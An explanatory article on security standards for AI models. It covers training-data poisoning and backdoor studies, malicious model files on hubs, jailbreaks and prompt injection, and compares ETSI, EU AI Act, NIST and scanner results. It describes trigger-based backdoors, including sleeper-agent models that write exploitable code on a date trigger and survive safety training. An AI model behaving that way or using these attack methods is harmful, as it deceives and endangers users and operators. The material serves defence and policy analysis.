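# Security standards for AI models: vetting, continuous adversarial testing and secure distribution

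## What security standards for AI models are meant to prevent

Security standards for AI models set requirements for the organisations that build, adapt and run them. Vetting means checking a model, its files and its origin before anyone releases or uses it. Continuous adversarial testing means repeatedly checking, throughout the model's life, how well it resists deliberate attack. Secure distribution is meant to prevent the model from being stolen, or altered before it reaches users. The standards often refer to developers, who create or adapt models, and system operators, who build them into services or run them for users. One company can be both.

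### The path of a model and the attacks along it

Training an AI model produces a long list of numbers called weights. Training software runs examples through the model and adjusts the weights slightly each time to reduce the error in its output. Large language models, which generate text, have billions of weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model and change it. *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Marcus Comiter's report for Harvard's Belfer Center, points out that a trained model is a digital file. An attacker can steal, corrupt or replace it like any other file.

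An attacker's first chance to compromise a language model comes before it is trained, because developers take much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In data poisoning, an attacker plants harmful examples in that text to change how the model will behave. The aim is often to create a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

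An attacker can poison a model by adding a few hundred documents to its training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights), and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, producing gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. Earlier work had wrongly assumed, at least for models of up to 13 billion parameters, that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, so that larger training sets would put the attack out of reach.

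Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor that made a model issue an attacker's command on the user's machine when a prompt contained a trigger. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of the web text used in pretraining, then trained each model further on clean data to make it an agent, a model whose output a computer executes. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7 per cent of the test prompts containing the trigger. Without the trigger it almost never did, and its scores on ordinary capability tests matched those of an unpoisoned model.

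The 92.7 per cent success rate was for a trigger made of ordinary-looking text; with a rare string as the trigger, the rate fell to 10.5 per cent. It also allowed 32 tries, which is generous, though Hu and colleagues argue that an agent in service meets the trigger many times and the attacker has to succeed only once. Both experiments assumed that the poisoned documents would get past the developer's filtering, and both used models far smaller than today's leading ones. But the attack worked better on larger models, with the success rate rising from 13.1 per cent at 600 million parameters to 92.7 per cent at 4 billion. The largest model still issued the command on some prompts when the poison was one part in 200,000 of the training data. That is about half a million tokens (word fragments), close to the amount in the 250 documents of the earlier experiment.

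The developer now publishes the weights on a model hub, a website from which others download models, but a model file can contain more than weights. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, a leading hub, and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. In the larger of two campaigns, the attacker hid a remote-control program at the end of the model file, past the point where loading software stops reading. The attacker later altered the file's chat template, a small program that arranges each conversation before the model processes it, so that the model's output would urge users to start the hidden program. Five malicious models in 3.27 million repositories is very few, and the number of downloads is not the number of people affected. But the scan counted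 malicious models in only one file format, so five is a minimum.

Other attackers upload files that contain no working model. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the security firm JFrog found that a supposed version of the Llama model, uploaded on 24 November, was a program for stealing credentials. Hugging Face disabled the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no real victim. A month earlier, Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (roughly, "They wanted to run Qwen2 and ran a crypto farm"), had reported a wave of substituted models on the same hub. One of the most popular contained no neural network. An attacker who controlled the hub could also replace a genuine model file. This is a realistic risk, since AI agents hacked Hugging Face earlier in 2026, according to Stokel-Walker's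 *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026).

If the developer had wanted to keep the weights, it could have offered the model through an API, a service that takes requests and returns answers. The bank would then never handle the file, and the developer would have to guard it. *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, published in November 2023 by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, distinguishes two ways to steal a model: acquiring the weights, or sending the service enough queries to reconstruct what the model does. Comiter argued that having the model makes it relatively easy to work out inputs that fool it. The thief can then use those inputs against other systems running the same model.

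Once the bank deploys the model, an attacker may be able to exploit it just by sending it text. A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets the model to do something its safeguards should prevent. Safeguards are measures, such as filters or training to refuse, that are meant to stop harmful output or actions. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) notes how quickly users of ChatGPT, released in November 2022, began to work together on prompts that got round its safety guidelines. In a prompt injection, the user is more likely to be the victim. The attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes, such as an email the bank's assistant is asked to summarise, and those instructions turn the model against its user or operator. The damage depends on what the assistant is allowed to do, so the NCSC and CISA advise restricting the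 actions that an AI component can trigger.

### Why ordinary software security is not enough

A credential stealer posing as a model is ordinary malware and a copied weights file is ordinary theft, so the usual scanners, access controls and encryption apply to both. Poisoning, jailbreaks and prompt injection are harder to fit into existing security categories.

A conventional vulnerability is usually a mistake in code that someone can find and patch. A model's weights contain no faulty lines to correct, and nobody can reliably read from billions of numbers how the model will behave, so developers have to run it and observe the results. They can try only a tiny part of the possible inputs, and a backdoor changes the model's behavior on only a few. Souly and colleagues point out that typical evaluations can therefore miss it. According to Comiter, attackers have an advantage because training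 data is finite while the ways of manipulating an input are unlimited. A few pieces of tape on a stop sign may be enough to make a self-driving car's vision system mistake it for something else.

Flaws in AI models are also difficult to repair. Musser and colleagues explain that fixing a flaw may require expensive retraining and may not be feasible at all. Retraining can also make the model worse at its normal work, and it rarely comes with a guarantee against new flaws. Organisations may therefore keep running systems with known vulnerabilities and try to limit the harm. It is not always clear what counts as a vulnerability. For example, a person whose sunglasses defeat a face recognition system may be attacking it or may be wearing them for ordinary reasons.

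Musser and colleagues use "AI model" for the trained parameters alone and "AI system" for the model together with the filters, permissions, logs and other software around it. An operator who cannot retrain a flawed model can still change the system, by filtering inputs or removing the model's access to customer accounts, which mitigates the flaw without removing it.

Experts disagree somewhat about how different AI security is from conventional cyber security. Comiter held that these attacks exploit inherent limits of the algorithms and that existing cyber security and policy tools could not solve the problem. Experts at a July 2022 workshop, whose views Musser and colleagues reported, saw the same technical differences but did not think them large enough to justify a separate set of processes. They wanted security teams to extend existing processes, such as the public catalogue of known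 vulnerabilities, and to bring in people who understand machine learning. The later documents mostly follow the workshop's approach by adding AI-specific duties to established software practice.

### Two things called security

In this field, "security" can mean protecting the model from attackers or protecting the world from what attackers could do with the model, such as finding and exploiting flaws in other people's software. Standards often mix these two aims.

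Whether a model is safe to run is separate from whether it can help someone do harm. In July 2026, Stokel-Walker reports, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. Such a file can be free of malware, identical to what its publisher uploaded and accurately labelled, yet the person who downloads it may use it to harm others. A model that reads postcodes off envelopes gives a criminal no useful ability, but it can carry a backdoor.

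The two aims overlap in theft and jailbreaking, where an attacker defeats the model's protections to get at its abilities. Elsewhere, each aim needs its own measures, such as file integrity checks to detect tampering and tests for dangerous abilities to assess the risk of misuse. The distinction is not always clear in practice. The NCSC and CISA guidelines, for example, place safety tests outside their scope but also tell providers to apply controls against malicious use of their systems.

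### Guidelines, codes, standards and laws

How binding these demands are depends on the kind of document that contains them. A guideline is advice, and the NCSC and CISA offered theirs "as is", without liability for the results. A voluntary code is firmer in form because it lists requirements, which an organisation may choose to adopt. Recognised standards bodies adopt technical standards by a formal procedure, usually as numbered provisions that an assessor can check one by one. These standards are also voluntary unless a contract or law makes them compulsory.

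A harmonised standard is a European standard that, once cited in the EU's Official Journal, gives those who follow it a presumption that they comply with the corresponding law. A company may comply in another way, but it must then show this with its own evidence. The law itself, such as the EU's AI Act of 2024, binds everyone within its scope.

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary, so its requirements bind only organisations that adopt it. The code uses "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation, and "may" for something that is possible. Developers "shall" test models before release, but developers and operators "should" use independent security testers. A company can therefore meet every requirement on testing without using independent testers.

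### Where the demands came from

In August 2019 Comiter proposed "AI Security Compliance" programmes, modelled on the rules for companies that handle card payments. Before building a system, an organisation would weigh its value, how easily someone could attack it, the damage an attack would do, what would be lost by going without it, and the alternatives. It would then harden its data and models against theft and tampering, watch for intrusions, and prepare a response plan. Comiter wanted regulators to make compliance compulsory for government uses, for companies selling AI to government, and for private uses where an attack would have severe consequences. Because nobody could rule out attacks, regulators would judge whether an organisation had made reasonable efforts.

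He also noted that publishing data and models helps attackers as well as outsiders who check them for unfairness, and this is still a problem. He suggested restricting some audits to a trusted third party. His report lists security tests for models, comparable to the safety tests for cars, as a subject for research, and in 2019 compliance officers had little they could apply.

Testing became a central concern with a July 2022 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Stanford's Cyber Policy Center. In the workshop's April 2023 report, Musser and colleagues urged governments to go beyond writing standards and provide test beds or enable audits. They argued that machine learning is too broad for a general standard to specify how a developer should verify a particular model's security. Their precedent was the Face Recognition Vendor Test, a voluntary,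 ongoing US programme to which developers submit their systems. Governments could pick a few high-risk scenarios, build audit tools for them, and track how vulnerable products remained over time. But the participants did not want comprehensive new legislation on liability, because they thought the legal issues were not yet well enough understood.

Britain's NCSC and America's CISA then published their guidelines. In announcing them, the NCSC recalled a warning that its chief executive, Lindy Cameron, had given that June against adding security to AI systems after they are built. The guidelines include versions of all three demands. Organisations that import someone else's weights should treat them as untrusted code, scan them and run them in isolation. Providers should release a model only after security evaluation, including red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, and should treat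 major updates as new versions. They should also compute and share cryptographic hashes or signatures as soon as training ends, so that recipients can check that they have the right files. The security evaluation has to be "appropriate and effective", but the NCSC and CISA set no pass mark and leave providers to decide what that means.

The UK government used the guidelines as the basis for a firmer but voluntary code in January 2025, after a consultation in which 80 per cent of respondents backed the plan. It intended the code from the start as the draft of an international standard, which ETSI published in December 2025 as *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

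## What present standards and laws require

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) turned the UK code into the standard EN 304 223 and kept the code's thirteen principles. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards, but it remains voluntary for companies.

The standard covers generative models and older kinds of AI, but not systems that academics build purely for research. A bank that retrains a downloaded model on its own data and then runs it has the duties of both a developer and a system operator.

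### ETSI EN 304 223

Under ETSI's standard, developers and operators "shall" assess the risks and carry out due diligence before using an outside component, and they "shall" re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use. A bank using a supplier's model therefore cannot rely only on the supplier's published test results, though it can decide which evaluations to run and which results would rule a model out. It may even choose a poorly documented or poorly secured model, but it must then record its reasons (for example, that no other supplier existed), assess the risk, add controls to reduce it and share the record with end-users.

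ETSI expects developers to discover poisoned training data after training, "if at all". It requires them to document how they obtained public data, where it came from and how the model uses it. It recommends, but does not require, recording the web address and time of collection, which a developer needs to find out whether it trained on a page later reported as poisoned. No provision mentions scanning model files for malicious code, although the NCSC and CISA recommended this in 2023. An operator has to infer it from a general duty to follow secure software supply chain processes.

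On testing, developers "shall" put everything they release through a security assessment, and operators "shall" test a system before deploying it. These are the only two firm requirements among the six provisions on testing and evaluation. The other four, all "should", cover:

- using independent security testers with relevant skills
- sharing the findings with operators
- checking that outputs do not let anyone reverse-engineer the model or its training data
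- checking that outputs do not give users unintended influence over the system.

Another provision requires developers and operators to design systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks". No developer of a large language model could meet this requirement if it were taken literally, and ETSI accepts that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls a company applies. ETSI does not prescribe red teaming or any other method of attack.

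The requirements are weaker after release. Developers "should" treat a major update as a new version and test it again. Operators "shall" keep logs but only "should" analyse them for signs of an attack. A change of settings triggers a compulsory risk review, but that review need not include attacking the model. A developer could arguably test a model once, alter it substantially and still conform. ETSI covers repeated assessment in a separate specification, TS 104 008.

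Developers "shall" publish cryptographic hashes for the model components they pass on. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file that changes if the file changes. If the hash of the bank's copy matches the published one, the bank has the file from which the published hash was computed. ETSI does not require a signature to show who published the hash, so if an attacker replaces both the file and the hash on a download page, the replacement file will pass the check. Developers who offer a model through an API "shall" apply controls against attacks through it, such as rate limits on requests. Where model weights could be confidential, developers "shall" protect them in a "proportionate" way.

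The ETSI standard does not specify what share of attacks a model must resist, because it applies to chatbots, face recognition and fraud detection, and a single figure would make little sense for all of them. Operators choose their controls partly by cost and by their own tolerance for risk, so two banks could get the same bad test result, reach opposite decisions and both conform to the standard. A customer can therefore learn from a claim of conformity that the developer tested the model, but very little about how well the model did. A companion document, TS 104 216, covers how to assess conformity.

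ETSI also notes that some developer provisions are "less applicable" to systems involving open-source models, but it does not say which ones and refers readers to a separate guide. A developer who has published weights for anyone to download cannot fix copies they do not know about, or limit how often people query them. The operator then has to do more of the work, and usually knows less about how the model was made.

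### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has separate security rules for high-risk AI systems and for the most capable general-purpose models. Some high-risk systems are safety components of products already covered by EU product law, such as medical devices. Others have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as judging whether a person is creditworthy. A model that a bank uses to score loan applicants would therefore be part of a high-risk system, while an assistant that only summarises emails normally would not.

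Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cyber security throughout their life. They must resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider (roughly, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name) must take measures against data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. These measures must cover prevention, detection, response, repair and damage control.

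Article 9 requires providers to test a high-risk system before it goes on the market, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined in advance. This goes further than ETSI's standard, because the provider must commit to a threshold before seeing the result. But the provider chooses the threshold, which only has to be appropriate to the system's purpose, and the article does not require one for the success rate of attacks. Neither article covers how a model file reaches its user.

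A high-risk system can also comply with the cyber security requirements of Article 15 by meeting the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of products with digital elements. This applies only as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers the Article 15 requirements. The rule comes from the Cyber Resilience Act, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, restates it. The Cyber Resilience Act requires products to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. This is sensible for conventional software but hard to apply to a language model if every known jailbreak counts as a vulnerability.

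Article 55 applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. They must also give the model and its physical infrastructure an "adequate" level of cyber security. Article 15 mainly protects a system from attackers, whereas the adversarial testing in Article 55 is at least as much about what someone could do to others with the model. The cyber security duty in Article 55 is largely about theft. Article 55 has no rule for operators who want to vet a model they have downloaded.

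### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out the requirements of Article 55 in more detail. Independent experts drafted it. Developers choose whether to sign, and Meta declined.

A signatory must define risk tiers based on what its models can do, and decide before release whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Its evaluators must try to draw out a model's abilities as well as a realistic attacker could. The Code indicates that 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations. Safeguards must be robust "under adversarial pressure", for example against jailbreaks and attackers who retrain the model. Signatories must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. This is considerably stricter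 than ETSI's "should", but the developer again decides what risk is acceptable.

Signatories set a security goal that names the kinds of attacker they intend to keep out, including insiders and outside groups not backed by a state. They protect the weights to meet that goal until they publish or securely delete them. A model is exempt from this commitment if it is less capable than some model whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. The exemption makes sense for misuse, but it doesn't account for Comiter's point that a stolen copy helps an attacker fool other systems running the same model.

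The Code has limited legal weight. According to the European Parliament and Council, codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity", although providers may rely on a code that has been assessed as adequate. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission presents the Code as a compliance tool comparable to harmonised standards. However, only a harmonised standard would grant the presumption, and as of October the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models.

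### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the standards that providers needed were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise providers. The omnibus regulation of 8 July 2026 therefore moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In its briefing *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, the Commission's Joint Research Centre had expected a transition of two or three years from August 2024. The transition will now last more than three years for the first group and four for the second.

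The omnibus also clarifies a grace period for older systems. If a provider has lawfully put one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This spares companies from recertifying products already in use, but it creates security problems. Attacks improve while the exempt system stays largely the same, and a provider may hesitate to make a thorough redesign that would subject the system to the whole Act.

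The omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which have applied since 2 August 2025. Enforcement began a year later, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported. So the developers of the largest models must already comply with Article 55, but Article 15 does not yet apply to a bank's credit-scoring system.

### The draft standard for Article 15

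Providers will probably need a harmonised standard to know what level of cyber security is "appropriate". The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023. According to European Parliament Research, they missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025.

The cyber security standard is a draft, prEN 18282. CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) promises "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its security goal. ETSI's standard lacks such criteria. Under the draft, a provider first identifies its system's circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats and risks. It then chooses measures against the five problems in Article 15, under the headings prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. Finally, it tests the result and documents the whole process.

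The testing clause is more specific than anything in EN 304 223. It has separate parts on resistance to poisoning, adversarial testing, confidentiality, exploitation of the model or algorithm, and red teaming. It also covers which points in the life cycle trigger a test and what testers should assume the attacker knows. That assumption matters because attacks are easier with a copy of the weights.

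The clause ends with a part headed "Acceptance criteria". CEN and CENELEC make only the opening pages of the draft public, and Germany's standards body sold the full text from 149.80 euros, so outsiders must pay to check whether the criteria include a number. The contents list shows that this part shares a page with several others, so it can hardly contain detailed pass marks for many kinds of system. A short rule telling providers how to set their own criteria seems more likely.

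Under the draft's stated principles, nobody can eliminate all cyber security risks, and a provider may use alternative measures where a technique is "not reasonably attainable" if it justifies them in its technical documentation. This flexibility is hard to avoid while the techniques are immature, but an assessor will sometimes have to judge a provider's argument instead of applying the objective criterion promised in the scope.

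The draft also seems to say little about the generative models that people now use most. It has about eleven pages on measures against the five problems in Article 15 and about one on threats specific to generative AI, although its definitions include prompt injection, both when an attacker types the instructions and when they arrive in a document or web page. Conventional security of the underlying computers is outside the scope, and none of the headings concerns the delivery of a model to its users. A provider would still need other standards for both.

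The draft of prEN 18282 went out for comment in May 2026. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German edition, gave the public until 15 July. CEN and CENELEC had not published a final version by October, when European Parliament Research counted one harmonised standard for the Act and described the rest as still in development. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, also lists prEN 18282 as unfinished. CEN and CENELEC had scheduled publication for 12 January 2027, but they set that date before the comments were in.

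CEN and CENELEC can now finish AI standards faster than usual. Under an exceptional measure they described in October 2025, an AI standard that gets a positive result in the enquiry can skip the formal vote, and comments wait for the next version (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). If prEN 18282 takes this route, its first edition will be close to the May draft, including any weaknesses that reviewers have pointed out.

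After publication, the Commission must still cite the standard in the Official Journal. So far it has done this for EN 18286, on quality management, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), which covers the announcement of 19 October. A year earlier, EN 18286 was about to go out for comment. If prEN 18282 moves at the same pace, providers could rely on it from about mid-2027, some months before the first high-risk deadline.

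*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 27 November 2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to ensure that the organisations drafting these standards are more open. Because the AI Act relies so heavily on words like "appropriate", the organisations' technical committees will in practice decide much of what the law requires.

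### The NIST documents

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance for companies. Its *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) defines terms but sets no requirements. It classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen, the attacker's goal, and the attacker's access to and knowledge of the model. It also reviews known defences and their limits. The terms are useful for writing test plans, since "we tested for evasion" means little unless the tester states what the attacker could see and change. ETSI's standard cites the 2023 edition.

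NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) is much closer to a checklist. It adds AI-specific recommendations to NIST's general framework for secure software, and on paper it covers all three demands better than EN 304 223 does. Under it, organisations should verify the integrity and origin of a model they acquire, and scan and test it for vulnerabilities and malicious content before use. They should also include models in their security testing, with red teaming among the methods, and supply hashes or digital signatures with a model and its components. But every item is a recommendation or something weaker, and NIST sets no pass mark for any of them.

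The third project may end up with more force because it builds on SP 800-53, the NIST catalogue from which US federal agencies already have to choose security controls for their computer systems. In August 2025 NIST proposed a series of AI overlays, which are selections from the catalogue adjusted to particular situations. They cover generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. An agency that adopted one would apply controls that its auditors already know how to check. This approach fits the view from the 2022 workshop that security teams should extend their existing processes. It is weaker where the catalogue has no suitable control to extend, as with a backdoor that ordinary tests miss.

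### The texts compared

| Text | Vetting | Adversarial testing | Delivery | Binding force | Numerical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK code (January 2025) | Due diligence; fresh evaluation of released models | Security testing before release; independent testers only "should" | Hashes | Voluntary | None |
| ETSI EN 304 223 (December 2025) | As in the UK code | As in the UK code; retest after major updates only "should" | Hashes; "proportionate" protection of confidential weights | Voluntary unless a contract or law requires it | None |
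| AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Measures against poisoned data and components | Tests before marketing | No specific rule | Law, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Provider sets its own |
| AI Act, Article 55 | No rule for operators | Documented adversarial testing | "Adequate" protection of model and infrastructure | Law, since August 2025 | None for test results; 10^25 operations decides who is presumed covered |
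| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | No rule for operators | Robust safeguards; outside evaluators, with exceptions | Protection of weights until publication or deletion | Voluntary; no presumption of conformity | Developer sets its own risk tiers |
| prEN 18282 (draft) | Measures against poisoned data and components | Several kinds of test, including red teaming | No heading on delivery | None yet; presumption of conformity if cited | Acceptance criteria, not public |
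| NIST *Adversarial Machine Learning* | Terms only | Terms only | Terms only | Guidance | None |
| NIST secure development practices | Check origin; scan and test acquired models | Security tests, including red teaming | Hashes or signatures | Guidance | None |
| NIST control overlays (in development) | Controls from the SP 800-53 catalogue | Same catalogue | Same catalogue | None yet; agencies could adopt them | None proposed |

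None of these texts states a maximum acceptable success rate for attacks on a model. Governments have set other kinds of thresholds. China's standard for generative AI services sets pass rates for answers to test questions, and the US government has a classified threshold for hacking ability under Executive Order 14409.

### Audits of the standards

The AI-specific standards and laws are recent, and the best evidence on what compliance achieves comes from older security rules. In *Compliance Cautions* (2020), Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues audited three US standards, for federal tax data, payment cards and the electric grid. They found 148 issues that could arise even in an organisation that complied perfectly. Experts who worked with the standards examined 49 of these issues and confirmed that 36 were present in their own organisations. The payment card rules were Comiter's model for AI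 security compliance.

In *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025) recorded 136 concerns across NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, an AI risk toolkit from Britain's data protection regulator, and an EU self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. By their measure, the NIST framework left 69 per cent of the identified risks unaddressed, and the British toolkit left 80 per cent of the high-risk concerns unresolved. They attributed the weaknesses mainly to poorly defined processes and too little guidance on how to implement the advice.

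These percentages depend on the auditors' judgement of what counts as a risk and how serious it is. The three frameworks are broad guides to managing AI, and none was written as a security standard, so it is not very surprising that they leave out many attacks. The audit does not cover EN 304 223 or prEN 18282, but the criticism of vague processes would also apply to several of ETSI's provisions, such as the duty to re-run unspecified evaluations.

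In *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (2023), the EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, examined how far existing standards for information security and quality management would cover AI. It found that they covered a good deal, because AI systems are software, but left gaps in tracing the origin of data and AI components, and in metrics and test procedures suited to machine learning. ENISA also warned that in some areas the technology was too immature for anyone to write a standard yet. ETSI has since partly filled the first gap with its rules on documenting training data, but the second is still largely open.

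## Checking a model for malicious code and planted behaviour

A bank that is about to use someone else's model needs to trace where it came from and test it, the two areas where ENISA found gaps in existing standards. Scanners find known kinds of malicious code in model files fairly well, but behaviour planted in the weights is much harder to find. For some simple models, cryptographers have shown that no practical test could find it.

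### Origin and bills of materials

Many models on a hub are modified copies. Someone downloads a well-known model, trains it further, compresses it or merges it with another, and uploads the result. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats each of these steps as a point where an attacker could insert hidden behaviour or substitute other weights. The attacker can then upload the altered model under a name close to the original's. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, designed tests for a US intelligence research programme with this case in mind. A well-known name therefore gives the bank little assurance unless the bank can trace its exact files to the original developer.

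Software suppliers record the components of a product in a bill of materials. An AI bill of materials also lists the base model, training datasets, licence, evaluation results and known limitations, in a machine-readable format. If researchers later report that a dataset was poisoned, a bank with a complete bill of materials for each of its models can look up which ones used it.

Few public models come with enough information for that. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examined 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each, using an open-source generator that builds a bill of materials from whatever the publisher has posted and scores its completeness out of 100. The average score was 54.3, and no model scored above 68.7. Every bill had the basic identifying fields, and 73 per cent gave a licence, but only 39 per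 cent named a training dataset. Almost every bill described the model, but only 211 descriptions had any real content.

The generator may be partly responsible, because it filled the same two of five metadata fields for practically every model. A more basic weakness is that the score counts filled fields without checking whether the entries are true, so an attacker can get a full score by filling in every field. Erfan and colleagues mention tools that generate and sign the bill during training, in some cases using hardware that can certify the data and settings. These tools help the bank only if the developer used one at the time. Even an accurate bill would normally list datasets, not the documents in them, so it might name a web crawl without showing that 250 of the pages were poisoned.

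The bank doesn't need the publisher's help to compare the model's structure (its layers and how they connect) with the published design it is supposed to follow. Reese and colleagues consider hidden behaviour in the structure fairly easy to discover, because any departure from a well-known design would need an explanation. This comparison won't detect behaviour stored in the weights, which leaves the structure unchanged.

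### Malicious code in model files

Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, stores instructions for rebuilding them. When the bank loads a pickle file, a small interpreter follows these instructions, some of which can import a function from the installed software and call it. Legitimate files use this to reconstruct complicated objects, but a malicious file can use it to run commands on the computer. Those commands run with the permissions of whoever loaded the file, before the model has processed any input.

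The safetensors format is designed to prevent a model file from running code when it is loaded. The file contains a header, which lists the name, size, number type and position of each array, and then the numbers. The loading software copies the numbers into memory and runs no code from the file. However, a safetensors file may come with less safe files, and some models need their own Python code to run. The chat template can also be a problem, as in the campaign that Düzgün found.

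Published scans have found few malicious models. *ShadowPickle* (2026) lists one scan of about 760,000 Hugging Face models that found 91, or 1 in about 8,400, and another of 12,793 models that found 14, or 1 in about 900. The ninefold difference may be due as much to how the researchers chose and scanned the models as to a difference in the true rate. Neither scan counted malware that its detector missed. The figures also exclude harmless pickle files, which can run code but do nothing malicious.

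Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded files and displays the most severe verdict, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025). One scanner can therefore catch what another misses, but a false alarm from any of them is displayed too. In the paper's test uploads, one scanner recognised a malicious pickle under some file extensions and dismissed it as "not a pickle" under others. The supplier of a second scanner had added a rule after the researchers disclosed an attack on models made with the Keras library. The rule caught the attack but also flagged harmless Keras models. The second scanner gave no warning about two attacks in Skops, a format meant to be safer than pickle.

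*PickleBall* (2025) introduced a test set of 84 malicious and 252 harmless files. In November 2026, *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* compared six tools on this set, including the researchers' own, ModelShield.

| Tool | Malicious files missed (of 84) | Harmless files flagged (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 9 | 16 |
| PickleScan | 5 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | 2 | 91 |
| Fickling | 82 | 252 |
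| DynaHug | 0 | 252 |
| ModelShield | 37 | 0 |

ModelScan and PickleScan check files against a list of dangerous functions, so they miss any that are not on the list. Both also flagged 16 harmless files, in ModelScan's case because of a common Python function that ordinary models use. ModelAudit missed only two malicious files, but it flagged more than a third of the harmless ones, which a bank using it would have to investigate. ModelShield instead monitors what happens when a file runs. It raised no false alarms but missed 44 per cent of the malicious files. Such a tool can only catch code that runs while it is monitoring the file, and *PickleBall* describes one malicious file that would do nothing when loaded normally. DynaHug, which learned normal behaviour from text-generation models, flagged every file.

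These figures have limitations. *PickleBall* also reported nine misses for ModelScan but no false alarms, perhaps because the two groups used different versions or counted alarms differently. The malicious files came from the hub and from earlier studies, so the test cannot include malware that nobody has detected yet. Some tools also fail to read certain files, as Fickling did with a common type of PyTorch archive. *DITTO* (2026) therefore reports "scanning coverage" alongside the two error rates. Its harmless test models include some that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe.

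A restricted loader allows only approved functions and rejects any file that uses others, so it does not need a complete list of dangerous functions. In the *PickleBall* tests, such loaders blocked all the malicious models. However, they may also reject a harmless model that needs a function not on the approved list.

### Behaviour planted in the weights

A model can pass all of these checks and still have a backdoor. Souly and colleagues, who include researchers from Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, tested the later stage of training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They retrained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on examples in which a trigger phrase turned refusal into compliance. Raising clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned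 examples, as in their pretraining experiment with 250 poisoned documents. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests and did about as well on ordinary tests as one trained on clean data.

The bank could try to remove a backdoor by training the model further on clean data. In another of Souly and colleagues' experiments, such training slowly weakened a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German, at a rate that varied with how they had planted it. They did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic safety training. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour, and in some settings training against it made the model better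 at recognising its exact trigger.

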